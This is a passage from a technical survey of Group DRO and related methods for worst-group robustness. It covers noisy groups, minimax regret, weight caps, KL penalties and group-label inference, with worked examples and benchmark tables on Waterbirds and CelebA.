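As the theory predicts, the multiplicative setting produced most of the improvement. The first row also helps explain the puzzling gain of 16.9 points that Sagawa and colleagues got on Waterbirds without strong regularisation. Over ten runs the gain was 7.1 points, which suggests that the effect is real but smaller than it appeared in the single pair of runs in 2019. The VS loss did less well on other data. On the small CelebA set, Wang and colleagues got 58.2% from the VS loss with Group DRO, slightly less than from cross-entropy with Group DRO.

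*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) extended the theory from rare classes to spurious features. Its linear model has noisy core and spurious features, like the one in the memorisation argument. If $\Delta_g$ is roughly proportional to group size and the other settings match it, the worst-group error goes to zero as the total signal becomes strong enough relative to the noise. This holds for any group imbalance, provided the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one and the inputs have more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. With the additive setting alone, the worst-group error can stay high under the same conditions.

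There are also theoretical reasons to doubt any remedy that still fits the training data perfectly. *Malign Overfitting* proves that, even in very simple settings, such a fit (interpolation) conflicts with invariance, meaning properties that people want from a classifier for fairness or robustness. Invariance is a different requirement from low error in every group, so this result does not contradict Behnia and colleagues, but it limits how much one can expect from a better loss function.

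### Separate data for the adversary

A new loss makes the network respond to the weights, but the weights still come from training losses, which are a poor guide to performance on new data once the network fits all the training data. Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024) address both problems in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*. Their method, Bi-level GDRO, gives the adversary its own dataset and repeats three steps during training.

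1. Train the network for one epoch on the training set with the current group weights.
2. Measure its error rate in each group on the adversary's dataset.
3. Update the group weights as in Group DRO, with these error rates in place of the training losses.

If the network has memorised a group's training examples but cannot generalise to new ones, that group now has a high error rate and gains weight. The adversary also uses the error rate directly, since it only has to measure it, not compute its gradient.

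For the network, they combine this with a temperature-scaled loss, TempLoss, which leaves negative margins unchanged and moves a positive margin $m$ towards $m/q_g$ as $m$ grows. In a group with a weight of 0.1, a margin of 5 counts almost as 50, so its loss is negligible and training does little to increase the margin. With a weight of 0.9, the same margin counts as only about 5.6. For fixed group weights and a linear classifier on separable features, the classifier's direction converges to that of the shortest vector that gives each group a margin of at least $q_g$. For the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that direction is $(0.9,0.1)$. The adversary's weights therefore set the final margins, so nobody has to guess in advance which groups will need larger ones.

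Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, with only a small L2 penalty and no early stopping. In CIFAR-10 and HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images, the groups are the classes. The table shows worst-group error.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Separate data | Separate data and TempLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.2% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.5% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 24.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
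| HAM10K | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| German Credit | 83.3% | 68.3% | 63.8% |

Separate data accounted for most of the improvement on four of the five datasets and just over half on Adult. TempLoss clearly helped only on Waterbirds. On German Credit, the results varied by more than 20 points between data splits, so the differences there mean little. Without separate data, the heavy-tailed loss and the VS loss did worse than plain Group DRO on Waterbirds, with errors of 36.3% and 39.9%. Plain Group DRO barely beat ERM's 33.8%, unlike in the ten-run comparison of Kini and colleagues.

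The best Waterbirds result corresponds to a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, about the same as the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues got from a strong penalty and a group adjustment. The newer method avoids the strong penalty but has not clearly improved on the older result. Its adversary also learns from held-out data, which plain Group DRO's adversary does not use, so the table compares methods that use different information.

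Martinez Gil and colleagues also trained models to minimise a mixture of 90% worst-group error and 10% average error. Average error can't exceed worst-group error, so the model with separate data and 16.5% worst-group error would have a mixed error of at most 16.5%. The model trained for the mixture did worse, at 24.9%, which is hard to explain. Something other than the objective, such as the choice of training settings, must have had a large effect on these runs.

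The convergence guarantee assumes that, for any group weights, the network comes within a fixed factor of the lowest possible weighted error on the adversary's data. It applies to a model picked at random from all those produced during training, not to the last one. A second guarantee limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error the adversary measured. If the adversary got fresh data in every round, this margin for four groups at 95% confidence would be about 5 percentage points with 1,000 examples in the smallest group, and about 20 points with 56.

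## Groups that are noisy or hard to fit

Strong regularisation, new loss functions and separate data for the adversary all make a network respond to the group weights again. The weights then move to the group with the highest loss, but training may not be able to lower that loss. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 20% of one group's examples in a two-class task. Unless the model memorises the errors, its average cross-entropy loss on that group can't fall below 0.50, which it reaches by giving the correct class a probability of 80%. On a cleanly labelled group, giving every correct label a probability of 61% produces the same loss. Group DRO treats the two groups as doing equally badly, although only the second can improve.

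### How one group takes over

Take the two-group game again, this time with a floor of 1.5 under group A's loss and none under B's:

$$L_A(\theta)=\theta^2+1.5,\qquad L_B(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2.$$

A has the larger loss whenever $\theta$ is above −0.25, so Group DRO minimises A's loss alone and picks $\theta=0$. This leaves B with an avoidable loss of 1.

A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss attainable on that group. Here this excess is $\theta^2$ for A and $(\theta-1)^2$ for B, and the larger of the two is smallest at $\theta=0.5$.

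| Objective | $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (Group DRO) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest excess loss | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If A's floor is some $c$ between 0 and 1 instead of 1.5, Group DRO gives $\theta=(1-c)/2$. As the floor rises, the model moves steadily closer to A's optimum, and once $c$ reaches 1, B has no influence.

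*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested this with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, flipping 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups and using a model that could not overfit. The noisy group's loss stayed above the others', and Group DRO ended up training on that group alone. It therefore gave no weight to the small clean group, which a robust method ought to protect. A rival method that also accounts for how the groups affect each other avoided this and had a lower worst-case error. The same pattern appeared with a ResNet-18 on images of handwritten digits.

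A network that memorises the wrong labels reduces the noisy group's training loss to zero, along with the other groups', and Group DRO then stops giving that group extra weight. The risk that a noisy group will dominate training therefore applies mainly to regularised networks, which are also the ones that benefit most from Group DRO.

Poor inputs, like wrong labels, can raise the lowest loss a model can reach on a group. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give the example of a group photographed with bad cameras. Group DRO then optimises for the bad photographs only, and small gains there can make the model much worse on every other group. Groups may also differ in how much information the model has about them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that two groups of patients from the same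 population can have different optimal losses simply because one has more medical tests on record.

### Subtracting each group's best attainable loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to minimise the largest excess loss, which they call regret:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big\{L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big\},\qquad L_g^*=\min_{\theta'}L_g(\theta').$$

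In their example, the model predicts a single number, and its loss is the squared error. The value is always 0.1 in group 1, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in group 2. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Excess on group 1 | Excess on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 on a group with no noise. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

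The training procedure needs only a small change. The weight update uses the excess loss in place of the loss:

$$q'_g=q_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,(L_g(\theta)-L_g^*)\big).$$

Only differences between the baselines $L_g^*$ matter here.

Estimating those baselines normally means training a separate model for each group, which adds $m$ training runs. If the networks can fit all their training data, each separate model reaches a training loss near zero, so the baselines are all near zero and subtracting them has almost no effect. Baselines for such networks have to come from held-out data.

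Errors in the baseline can also hurt small groups. A network trained on 56 images of waterbirds on land will probably be poor, which makes the baseline too high and the group's excess too low. In the worked example, if we wrongly put B's best loss at 0.4 instead of 0, the method picks $\theta=0.3$ and leaves B with a loss of 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 it would have with the correct baseline.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, an earlier version of their paper, suggest training each group's separate model on that group's examples at full weight and on all other examples at a reduced weight, chosen by validation performance on the group itself. They also point out that no joint model can beat a correctly estimated baseline. A negative excess loss on held-out data therefore suggests that the baseline is too high or that the held-out sample is too small.

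Agarwal and Zhang prove that, for bounded and Lipschitz losses, the excess loss on every group is at most the best achievable worst-case excess plus a sampling error. For groups within one training set, that error is of order $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ for the smallest group, and it appears in the bound for every group, even the large ones.

A scaled version divides each group's excess loss by a number that grows as the group gets smaller, so that each group's guarantee includes only that group's sampling error. This works well if a single model is best for every group, but otherwise it can lead to much higher loss on small groups. With the Waterbirds counts, the scaled objective gives an excess loss on waterbirds on land the same weight as an excess about nine times smaller on landbirds on land.

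Minimax regret can also make the worse choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, with their small constant set to 0.01, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups and a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. A third has losses of 0 and 1, so the baselines for the two groups are 0 and 0.4. The excess losses are then 0.5 and 0.5 for the first model and 0.51 and 0 for the second. Minimax regret selects the first model, although it is only 0.01 better on the first group and is 0.5 worse on the second. Group DRO selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably right. However, the problem comes from taking a maximum, and Group DRO would make the same bad choice if the losses themselves were 0.5 and 0.5 for one model and 0.51 and 0 for the other.

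### Calibration terms

Słowik and Bottou subtract an arbitrary constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big\{L_g(\theta)-r_g\big\}.$$

Setting all the constants $r_g$ equal gives Group DRO, and setting $r_g=L_g^*$ gives minimax regret. The group adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues is another special case, with $r_g=-C/\sqrt{n_g}$. It gives small groups more weight, whereas an overestimated baseline gives them less.

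For regression, one can set $r_g$ to the variance of the target within the group, an option that Słowik and Bottou take from Meinshausen and Bühlmann. The objective then maximises the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group. This choice requires no extra training runs, but it corrects only for differences in the target's variance. Suppose two groups have the same variance, but the inputs can explain 90% of it in one and 10% in the other. The two constants are equal, so the objective reduces to plain Group DRO and the less predictable group dominates.

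The software in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) lets users choose whether to minimise the largest squared error, negative reward or regret across groups. In the paper's simulations, the forests beat a neural network trained with Group DRO, but both minimised the largest squared error, so the comparison does not show which objective is better.

The freedom to choose $r_g$ is also a weakness. Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum $\theta^*$ of any fixed weighting of the groups is also a local minimum of the calibrated objective, if we set $r_g=L_g(\theta^*)$. With these constants, the calibrated objective is zero at $\theta^*$, and a nearby model could make it negative only by lowering every group's loss. That would also lower the weighted average, which contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of that average.

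In the worked example, ERM on data with nine examples from A for every one from B gives $\theta=0.1$, with losses of 1.51 on A and 0.81 on B. If we set $r_A=1.51$ and $r_B=0.81$, the robust solution of the calibrated objective is also $\theta=0.1$. We can therefore justify even ordinary training by choosing suitable constants. Słowik and Bottou conclude that setting the constants means stating which results are acceptable, and that mathematics cannot settle this.

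### Capping the weights

A different approach limits how much weight any group can have, without asking why its loss is high. Soma and colleagues restrict the adversary to weights of at most $1/(pm)$, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. If $p=k/m$ for a whole number $k$, the cap is $1/k$. The adversary does best by giving $1/k$ to the worst group, then to the next worst, and so on until it runs out of weight after $k$ groups. The objective is therefore the average loss of the $k$ worst groups:

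$$\min_\theta\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_i^{\downarrow}(\theta),$$

where $L_i^{\downarrow}$ is the $i$-th largest group loss. Setting $k=1$ gives Group DRO, and $k=m$ gives the plain average over groups. Oren and colleagues had also capped their topic weights, but in proportion to each topic's share of the data.

The cap needs a value for $k$ but no baselines. It helps as long as noisy groups are few compared with $k$. With ten groups and $k=3$, one noisy group takes a third of the weight and two other groups share the rest, but three noisy groups would take all of it. The cap also limits the worst group's weight even when that group is clean and merely rare, which removes some of the protection that Group DRO is meant to provide.

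In the worked example, $k=2$ weights A and B equally and gives $\theta=0.5$, the same as minimax regret. The two methods agree here because the loss curves have the same shape. If B's loss were $4(\theta-1)^2$, equal weights would give $\theta=0.8$, with excess losses of 0.64 on A and 0.16 on B, whereas minimax regret would give $\theta=2/3$, with an excess loss of 0.44 on both.

Soma and colleagues generalise the average to a weighted sum of the group losses, ranked from largest to smallest, $\sum_i\alpha_i L_i^{\downarrow}(\theta)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ never increase from one rank to the next. With three groups, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would make the worst group's loss count most while still including the other two.

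### A penalty for leaving uniform weights

A softer limit charges the adversary for moving away from equal weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) does this for speech models with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\Big\{\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)-\lambda\sum_g q_g\ln(m\,q_g)\Big\}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from equal weights. For a fixed model, the best weights have a closed form.

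1. The weights must sum to one, so at the maximum the derivative of the expression in braces has the same value for every group: $L_g-\lambda\ln(m\,q_g)-\lambda=\text{constant}$.
2. Solving for $q_g$ shows that it is proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. Rescaling gives
$$q_g=\frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}.$$
3. These weights satisfy $\lambda\ln(m\,q_g)=L_g-\lambda\ln\big(\frac1m\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}\big)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the losses and leaves
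$$\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_g e^{L_g(\theta)/\lambda}\Big).$$

The result is a soft maximum of the group losses with temperature $\lambda$. This soft maximum is at most $\lambda\ln m$ below the largest loss and never above it. It approaches the ordinary maximum as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the average over groups as $\lambda$ grows. The GOOD library's update, which resets the weights at every batch, computes these weights from the batch losses, with $\lambda=1/\eta_q$.

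In the worked example, the best $\theta$ for given weights equals the weight on B, which leads to the following solutions.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on A | $\theta$ | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The penalty needs no baselines either, but $\lambda$ has to suit the size of the differences between the group losses. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty hardly limits the noisy group's weight, and at $\lambda = 10$ the method is almost the same as fixed equal weighting. Like the cap, the penalty also limits the weight of groups that deserve more.

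Cao and colleagues' guarantee for a single neuron holds with either a KL-divergence or a chi-squared penalty, but one very noisy group weakens it for all the other groups.

### Tests of penalised weights

Johnny and colleagues report results for several penalty strengths on their two CT scan tasks. One is to detect COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, and the other is to tell four lung conditions apart in men and women. The scores are averages of F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

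| Penalty strength | COVID-19 score | Lung condition score | F1 for squamous cancer in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.804 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.726 | 0.787 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.64 |

Johnny and colleagues recommend a penalty strength of 0.5. They say the result drops to 0.726 at 0.3 because the penalty pushes the weights too close to uniform, but a stronger penalty should then do even worse. The penalty also has no effect on training in their published equations. If the code follows these equations, all four rows come from plain Group DRO and differ only by random variation. Either way, the gain of 0.01 to 0.02 over no penalty is small compared with the swings between neighbouring rows.

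In the same experiment, every method scored close to zero on COVID-19 at one hospital. The validation set contains no COVID-19 scans from that hospital, so no model could have found any, though Johnny and colleagues attribute the scores to a different scanner or imaging protocol. The missing scans also limit even a perfect classifier to an overall score of 0.875. A group can therefore look impossible to fit because of a fault in the evaluation, which is worth checking for before subtracting a high floor.

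Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn the penalty's strength instead of choosing it by hand. Their penalty is the squared distance from equal weights,

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_g\Big(q_g-\frac1m\Big)^2,$$

which, unlike the KL penalty, can set a low-loss group's weight to exactly zero. The method solves two nested problems. The inner one fits the network's last layer to the training data by penalised Group DRO. The outer one adjusts $\kappa$ and all the earlier layers to lower the worst group's loss on validation data.

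The tests use datasets in which the smallest group changes between training and testing. In CelebA, for instance, blond men wear glasses only in the test images. CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, and CivilComments contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Worst group, Group DRO | Worst group, learned penalty | Average, Group DRO | Average, learned penalty |
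|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 71.3% | 73.9% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| CelebA | 59.2% | 77.0% | 92.7% | 90.1% |
| CivilComments | 34.8% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 79.1% |

The improvements in the worst group are large on two datasets, but the penalty may contribute little to them. The outer problem trains most of the network on validation data, which Group DRO does not train on. On CMNIST, the validation images even show the change that appears in the test set.

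Shen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a version for data with few group labels, which they ran both with $\kappa$ fixed at 1 and with $\kappa$ learned. Learning $\kappa$ raised worst-group accuracy from 71.0% to 71.7% on CMNIST, from 73.3% to 76.7% on CelebA and from 68.0% to 68.2% on CivilComments. With three runs each, and a spread of 3 to 5 points on CelebA, these gains could be due to chance. In another version, which also guards against changes within groups, an ordinary grid search over the settings did nearly as well as learning them. Learning the penalty probably helps mainly by reducing the number of tuning runs.

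None of these experiments varied the amount of noise in a group. They test whether limiting the weights helps in general, but they don't show how well a penalty works when a noisy group dominates training, as one did in *Focus on the Common Good*.

### Should unavoidable loss count?

The choice between loss and excess loss is partly moral. On a Rawlsian reading, the worst-off group has priority whatever the cause of its loss. In the worked example, A's loss is at least 1.5 and B's is at most 1 at the parameter values in question. Moving from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=0.5$ raises A's loss to benefit B, which was already better off.

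On the regret reading, only avoidable loss counts. The 1.5 in A's loss is the same under every model, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing $\theta=0$ saves A 0.25 of avoidable loss but adds 0.75 to B's.

The regret reading is most convincing when the floor is pure chance, as with the coin, and less so when the floor reflects how people collected the data. If a hospital serving poorer patients has old scanners and runs fewer tests, its best attainable loss is high, and subtracting that loss treats the disadvantage as unavoidable. The best attainable loss always depends on the data and the kind of model used. Defenders of regret can reply that reweighting will not replace the scanners, and that making the model worse for everyone else does little to help the hospital's patients.

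Słowik and Bottou give an example with a linear classifier on two artificial subpopulations. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while Group DRO classified 83% and 82%. Group DRO is clearly better on the Rawlsian reading, but on the regret reading the comparison depends on how well a separate classifier could do on the minority. If it could reach 97%, the minority still has the larger shortfall under Group DRO, but if it could reach only 83%, the majority has given up 14 points while the minority is one point below its best.

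The calibrated objective also allows subtracting only part of a group's floor. In the worked example, subtracting 1.0 of A's 1.5 gives $\theta=0.25$, which leaves A with an excess of about 0.06 and B with about 0.56. Someone who thinks a group's floor is due partly to bad luck and partly to neglect could subtract only the part due to bad luck, if they could measure it.

Both readings support Słowik and Bottou's recommendation to train a separate model for each group first and check whether the results are acceptable. If a group's results are not, no choice of weights or constants will make them acceptable, and that group needs better data or a better model.

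## Where group labels come from and what happens when they are wrong

Subtracting a group's unavoidable loss or capping its weight makes sense only if the groups are right. Group DRO needs group labels during training to compute each group's loss. People also use the labels in tuning, to pick the penalty strength, the number of epochs and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and in testing, to measure how well the final model does on each group.

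### Labels matter more for tuning than for training

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much group labels help in tuning. Its method, JTT, needs no group labels in training. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for Group DRO and for JTT under two ways of choosing JTT's settings.

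| Method | Group labels before testing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, tuned for average accuracy | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| JTT, tuned for worst-group accuracy | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO, tuned for worst-group accuracy | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Labelling the validation set raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Labelling the training set as well added another 5 and 8 points, although that step also changed the method. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, which let networks fit all their training data and made group weights lose their effect.

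Test labels can't improve a model, but without them nobody can tell whether the other labels did any good.

### How many validation examples are enough

The Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, and about 135 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. If it had the same proportions as the training set, there would be about 14. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning on a skewed set would probably be harder and noisier.

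The size of the problem is easy to work out. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and we measure it on $n$ random examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=20$, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points. A model that gets 16 of 20 examples right has a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of roughly 58% to 92%.

Suppose two settings with true accuracies of 80% and 85% are each scored on 20 examples. If their errors are independent, the worse setting scores higher about 26% of the time and ties another 15%. The winning score also tends to overstate the setting's true accuracy. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best of their ten scores will average about 93%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 examples, but CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men.

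A small validation set can still rule out terrible settings. Liu and colleagues repeated JTT's tuning with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, and still got 86.9% worst-group accuracy. With a twentieth they got 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set, with about nine blond men, was enough for 82.2%. A handful of examples can separate a setting that scores 40% from one that scores 80%, but not 84% from 87%. The small Waterbirds sets were drawn from a balanced validation set, and a tenth of a skewed one would have only one or two waterbirds on land.

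Even an exact validation score can mislead if the groups leave out something that later changes. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with the positive label four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed the ratio for testing. Worst-group accuracy before the reversal did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it. This may be because the paper groups its data by source. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a source's negative examples and 60% of its positive ones. If the share of positive examples rises from 20% to 80%, accuracy on that source falls from 88% to 67%, even though the model has not changed. Grouping by both source and label would have shown the 60% accuracy before the reversal.

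### The 64-group test on CelebA

In a 2020 test, Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave Group DRO the wrong groups. They replaced gender with wearing lipstick, a related attribute, and added four distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and the hair-colour label make $2^6=64$ groups. They trained with the same strong L2 penalty as in the main CelebA experiment.

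Group DRO trained with the wrong groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, measured on the original four groups. It reached 86.7% with the right groups, and ERM with the same penalty reached 37.8%, so training with the wrong groups still gave 84% of the improvement over ERM. With its own tuning, ERM reached 47.8%, which is 31 points below group DRO with the wrong groups.

The distractors should do little harm in principle. A group's loss is a weighted average of the losses of its parts, so if training keeps every part's loss below some level $M$, the whole group's loss is below $M$ too. Splitting groups further therefore preserves this guarantee, and the only drawback is that each group has fewer examples. If nearly all the 1,387 blond men in the training set are labelled as not wearing lipstick, they are spread over 16 groups, with an average of about 87 in each.

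Replacing the gender label with a lipstick label is riskier, because it groups blond men with blond women who wear no lipstick. If men make up a share $s$ of such a group and the group's average loss is at most $M$, the men's average loss can be as high as $M/s$, or $2M$ if they are half the group. If the replacement label were unrelated to gender, men would make up about 6% of each blond group, and the limit would be about $17M$, too loose to protect them.

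The experiment changed the attribute and added distractors together, so it can't show which of them caused the 7.8-point drop. The drop is also only about two standard errors if blond men were the worst group in both runs. The test does show that a good stand-in can be enough, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess the groups.

### Inferring groups from a first model

When the training data have no group labels, the usual approach is to train an ordinary model first and use its errors to guide further training. This depends on the errors helping to identify the groups on which the model does poorly.

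JTT relies on the first model's mistakes, so that model must have learned the shortcut without yet memorising the exceptions. A network that fits all its training data makes no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and less well outside that range. Liu and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the number of epochs and the extra weight on those mistakes.

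The collected mistakes are only a rough guide to the minority. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the collection. By the published rates, more than half of the collection was waterbirds on water, a group that fits the shortcut. Extra weight on this group also helps because waterbirds are rare overall, and removing those images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every collected image for a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%), so the weight each group receives matters far more than which images are collected.

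Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use the first model's features instead. Their method, GEORGE, works as follows.

1. Train a model with ERM and take the outputs of its last hidden layer.
2. Compress these features to fewer dimensions and cluster them separately within each class. An automatic score sets the number of clusters, and a further search looks for small clusters that the first pass missed.
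3. Train a new model by Group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the epoch with the highest worst-cluster validation accuracy.

This works only if the hidden groups are separated in the first model's features. If two groups had identical feature distributions, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a large accuracy gap means that their features differ. But a clustering algorithm may not pick up the difference. On CelebA, blond men made up only 14% of the cluster that matched them best. Features from a separately pretrained network raised this share to 93% and worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other datasets the original features worked better, and Sohoni and colleagues leave open how to choose between the two sets of features automatically.

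GEORGE can be tuned without group labels, but this lowers its worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds it reached 76.2%, and choosing the epoch by true worst-group accuracy would have given 83.8%. The clusters can also replace missing group labels in the test set, but they overestimate worst-group accuracy. For the ERM model on Waterbirds, the worst cluster's accuracy was 76.8%, while the worst true group's was 63.3%.

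EIIL, the method that Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose, searches for a revealing split directly. It gives every training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, one of two. The first model $f$ stays fixed, and the search adjusts the probabilities to maximise

$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)\right|_{w=1}.$$

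The dummy number $w$ scales the model's outputs, and $N$ is the number of examples. A large derivative means the outputs are much too strong or too weak for that environment. If the first model uses only the background, the split that makes the derivatives largest puts the birds that match their backgrounds in one environment and the mismatched birds in the other. Group DRO can then train with these two environments as its groups.

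The search depends on a first model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by varying the share of wrong labels. With 25% wrong labels, colour predicts the training label better than shape does, so the first model learns colour and EIIL succeeds. With fewer than 10%, the first model learns shape and EIIL fails, but ordinary training was already fine in that case. Worst-group validation accuracy could show which case applies, but it requires group labels. They used it for tuning on CivilComments and reused earlier researchers' settings where they could.

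In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build the groups into the network. After a first round of training, each class is split into an "easy" branch for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then learns to predict class and branch together, and may split again. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

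Their analysis puts a number on the assumption about the first model. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute matches the label, and suppose the model's prediction follows the attribute except with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of minority examples among its mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes if $\varepsilon=0.02$ but only 17% if $\varepsilon=0.2$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ their share falls to 5%, the same as in the whole dataset, so the mistakes carry no information about the groups. About 46% of the actual mistakes JTT collected on Waterbirds were minority images.

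Garg and colleagues tune without group labels, using the lowest validation accuracy among groups defined by the tree's predictions. They also compiled worst-group results for the other methods, mostly from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with true training labels | Yes | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Yes | 87.3% | 81.3% |
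| GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Classification tree | No | 88.0% | 86.1% |

Creager and colleagues themselves reported 78.7% for EIIL on Waterbirds, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. But tuning without labels has clearly improved since JTT's 62.5%. Garg and colleagues also list ExMap, which clusters heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction, at 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA without any group labels. Neither result shows that labels are unnecessary on new data. Both methods need a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real feature, and these benchmarks are popular because they have one.

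### When a group itself changes

Even with correct labels, Group DRO doesn't protect against changes in the examples within a group after training, because it treats each group's distribution $P_g$ as fixed. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may also represent their group poorly.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the adversary alter the examples as well as the group weights. Let $z(x)$ be the features of image $x$ in the last hidden layer and $h_\theta$ the final layer that classifies them. The training objective is

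$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon_g}\ell\big(h_\theta(z'),y\big)\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features a short way in the direction that raises the loss, keeps them within distance $\varepsilon_g$ of where they started, and then updates the group weights and the model as in Group DRO. The label stays the same. The allowed distance is larger for small groups because their samples are less reliable. In Waterbirds, it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. When the distances are small, the effect is similar to a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the features.

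Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing. In the coloured digits, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using corrected species labels for Waterbirds.

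| Dataset | Group DRO, unchanged | Group DRO, shifted | New method, unchanged | New method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

On CelebA, Group DRO lost nearly 30 points when the test group was shifted to blond men with glasses, and the new method lost 18. This test group is probably small, because CelebA has few blond men with glasses. The new method's gain on the digits is less certain, because Group DRO's results there had a spread of 8 points over three runs.

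Adding glasses to the group definitions would not have solved the problem, because the group of blond men with glasses would have had no training examples.

### Choosing the groups

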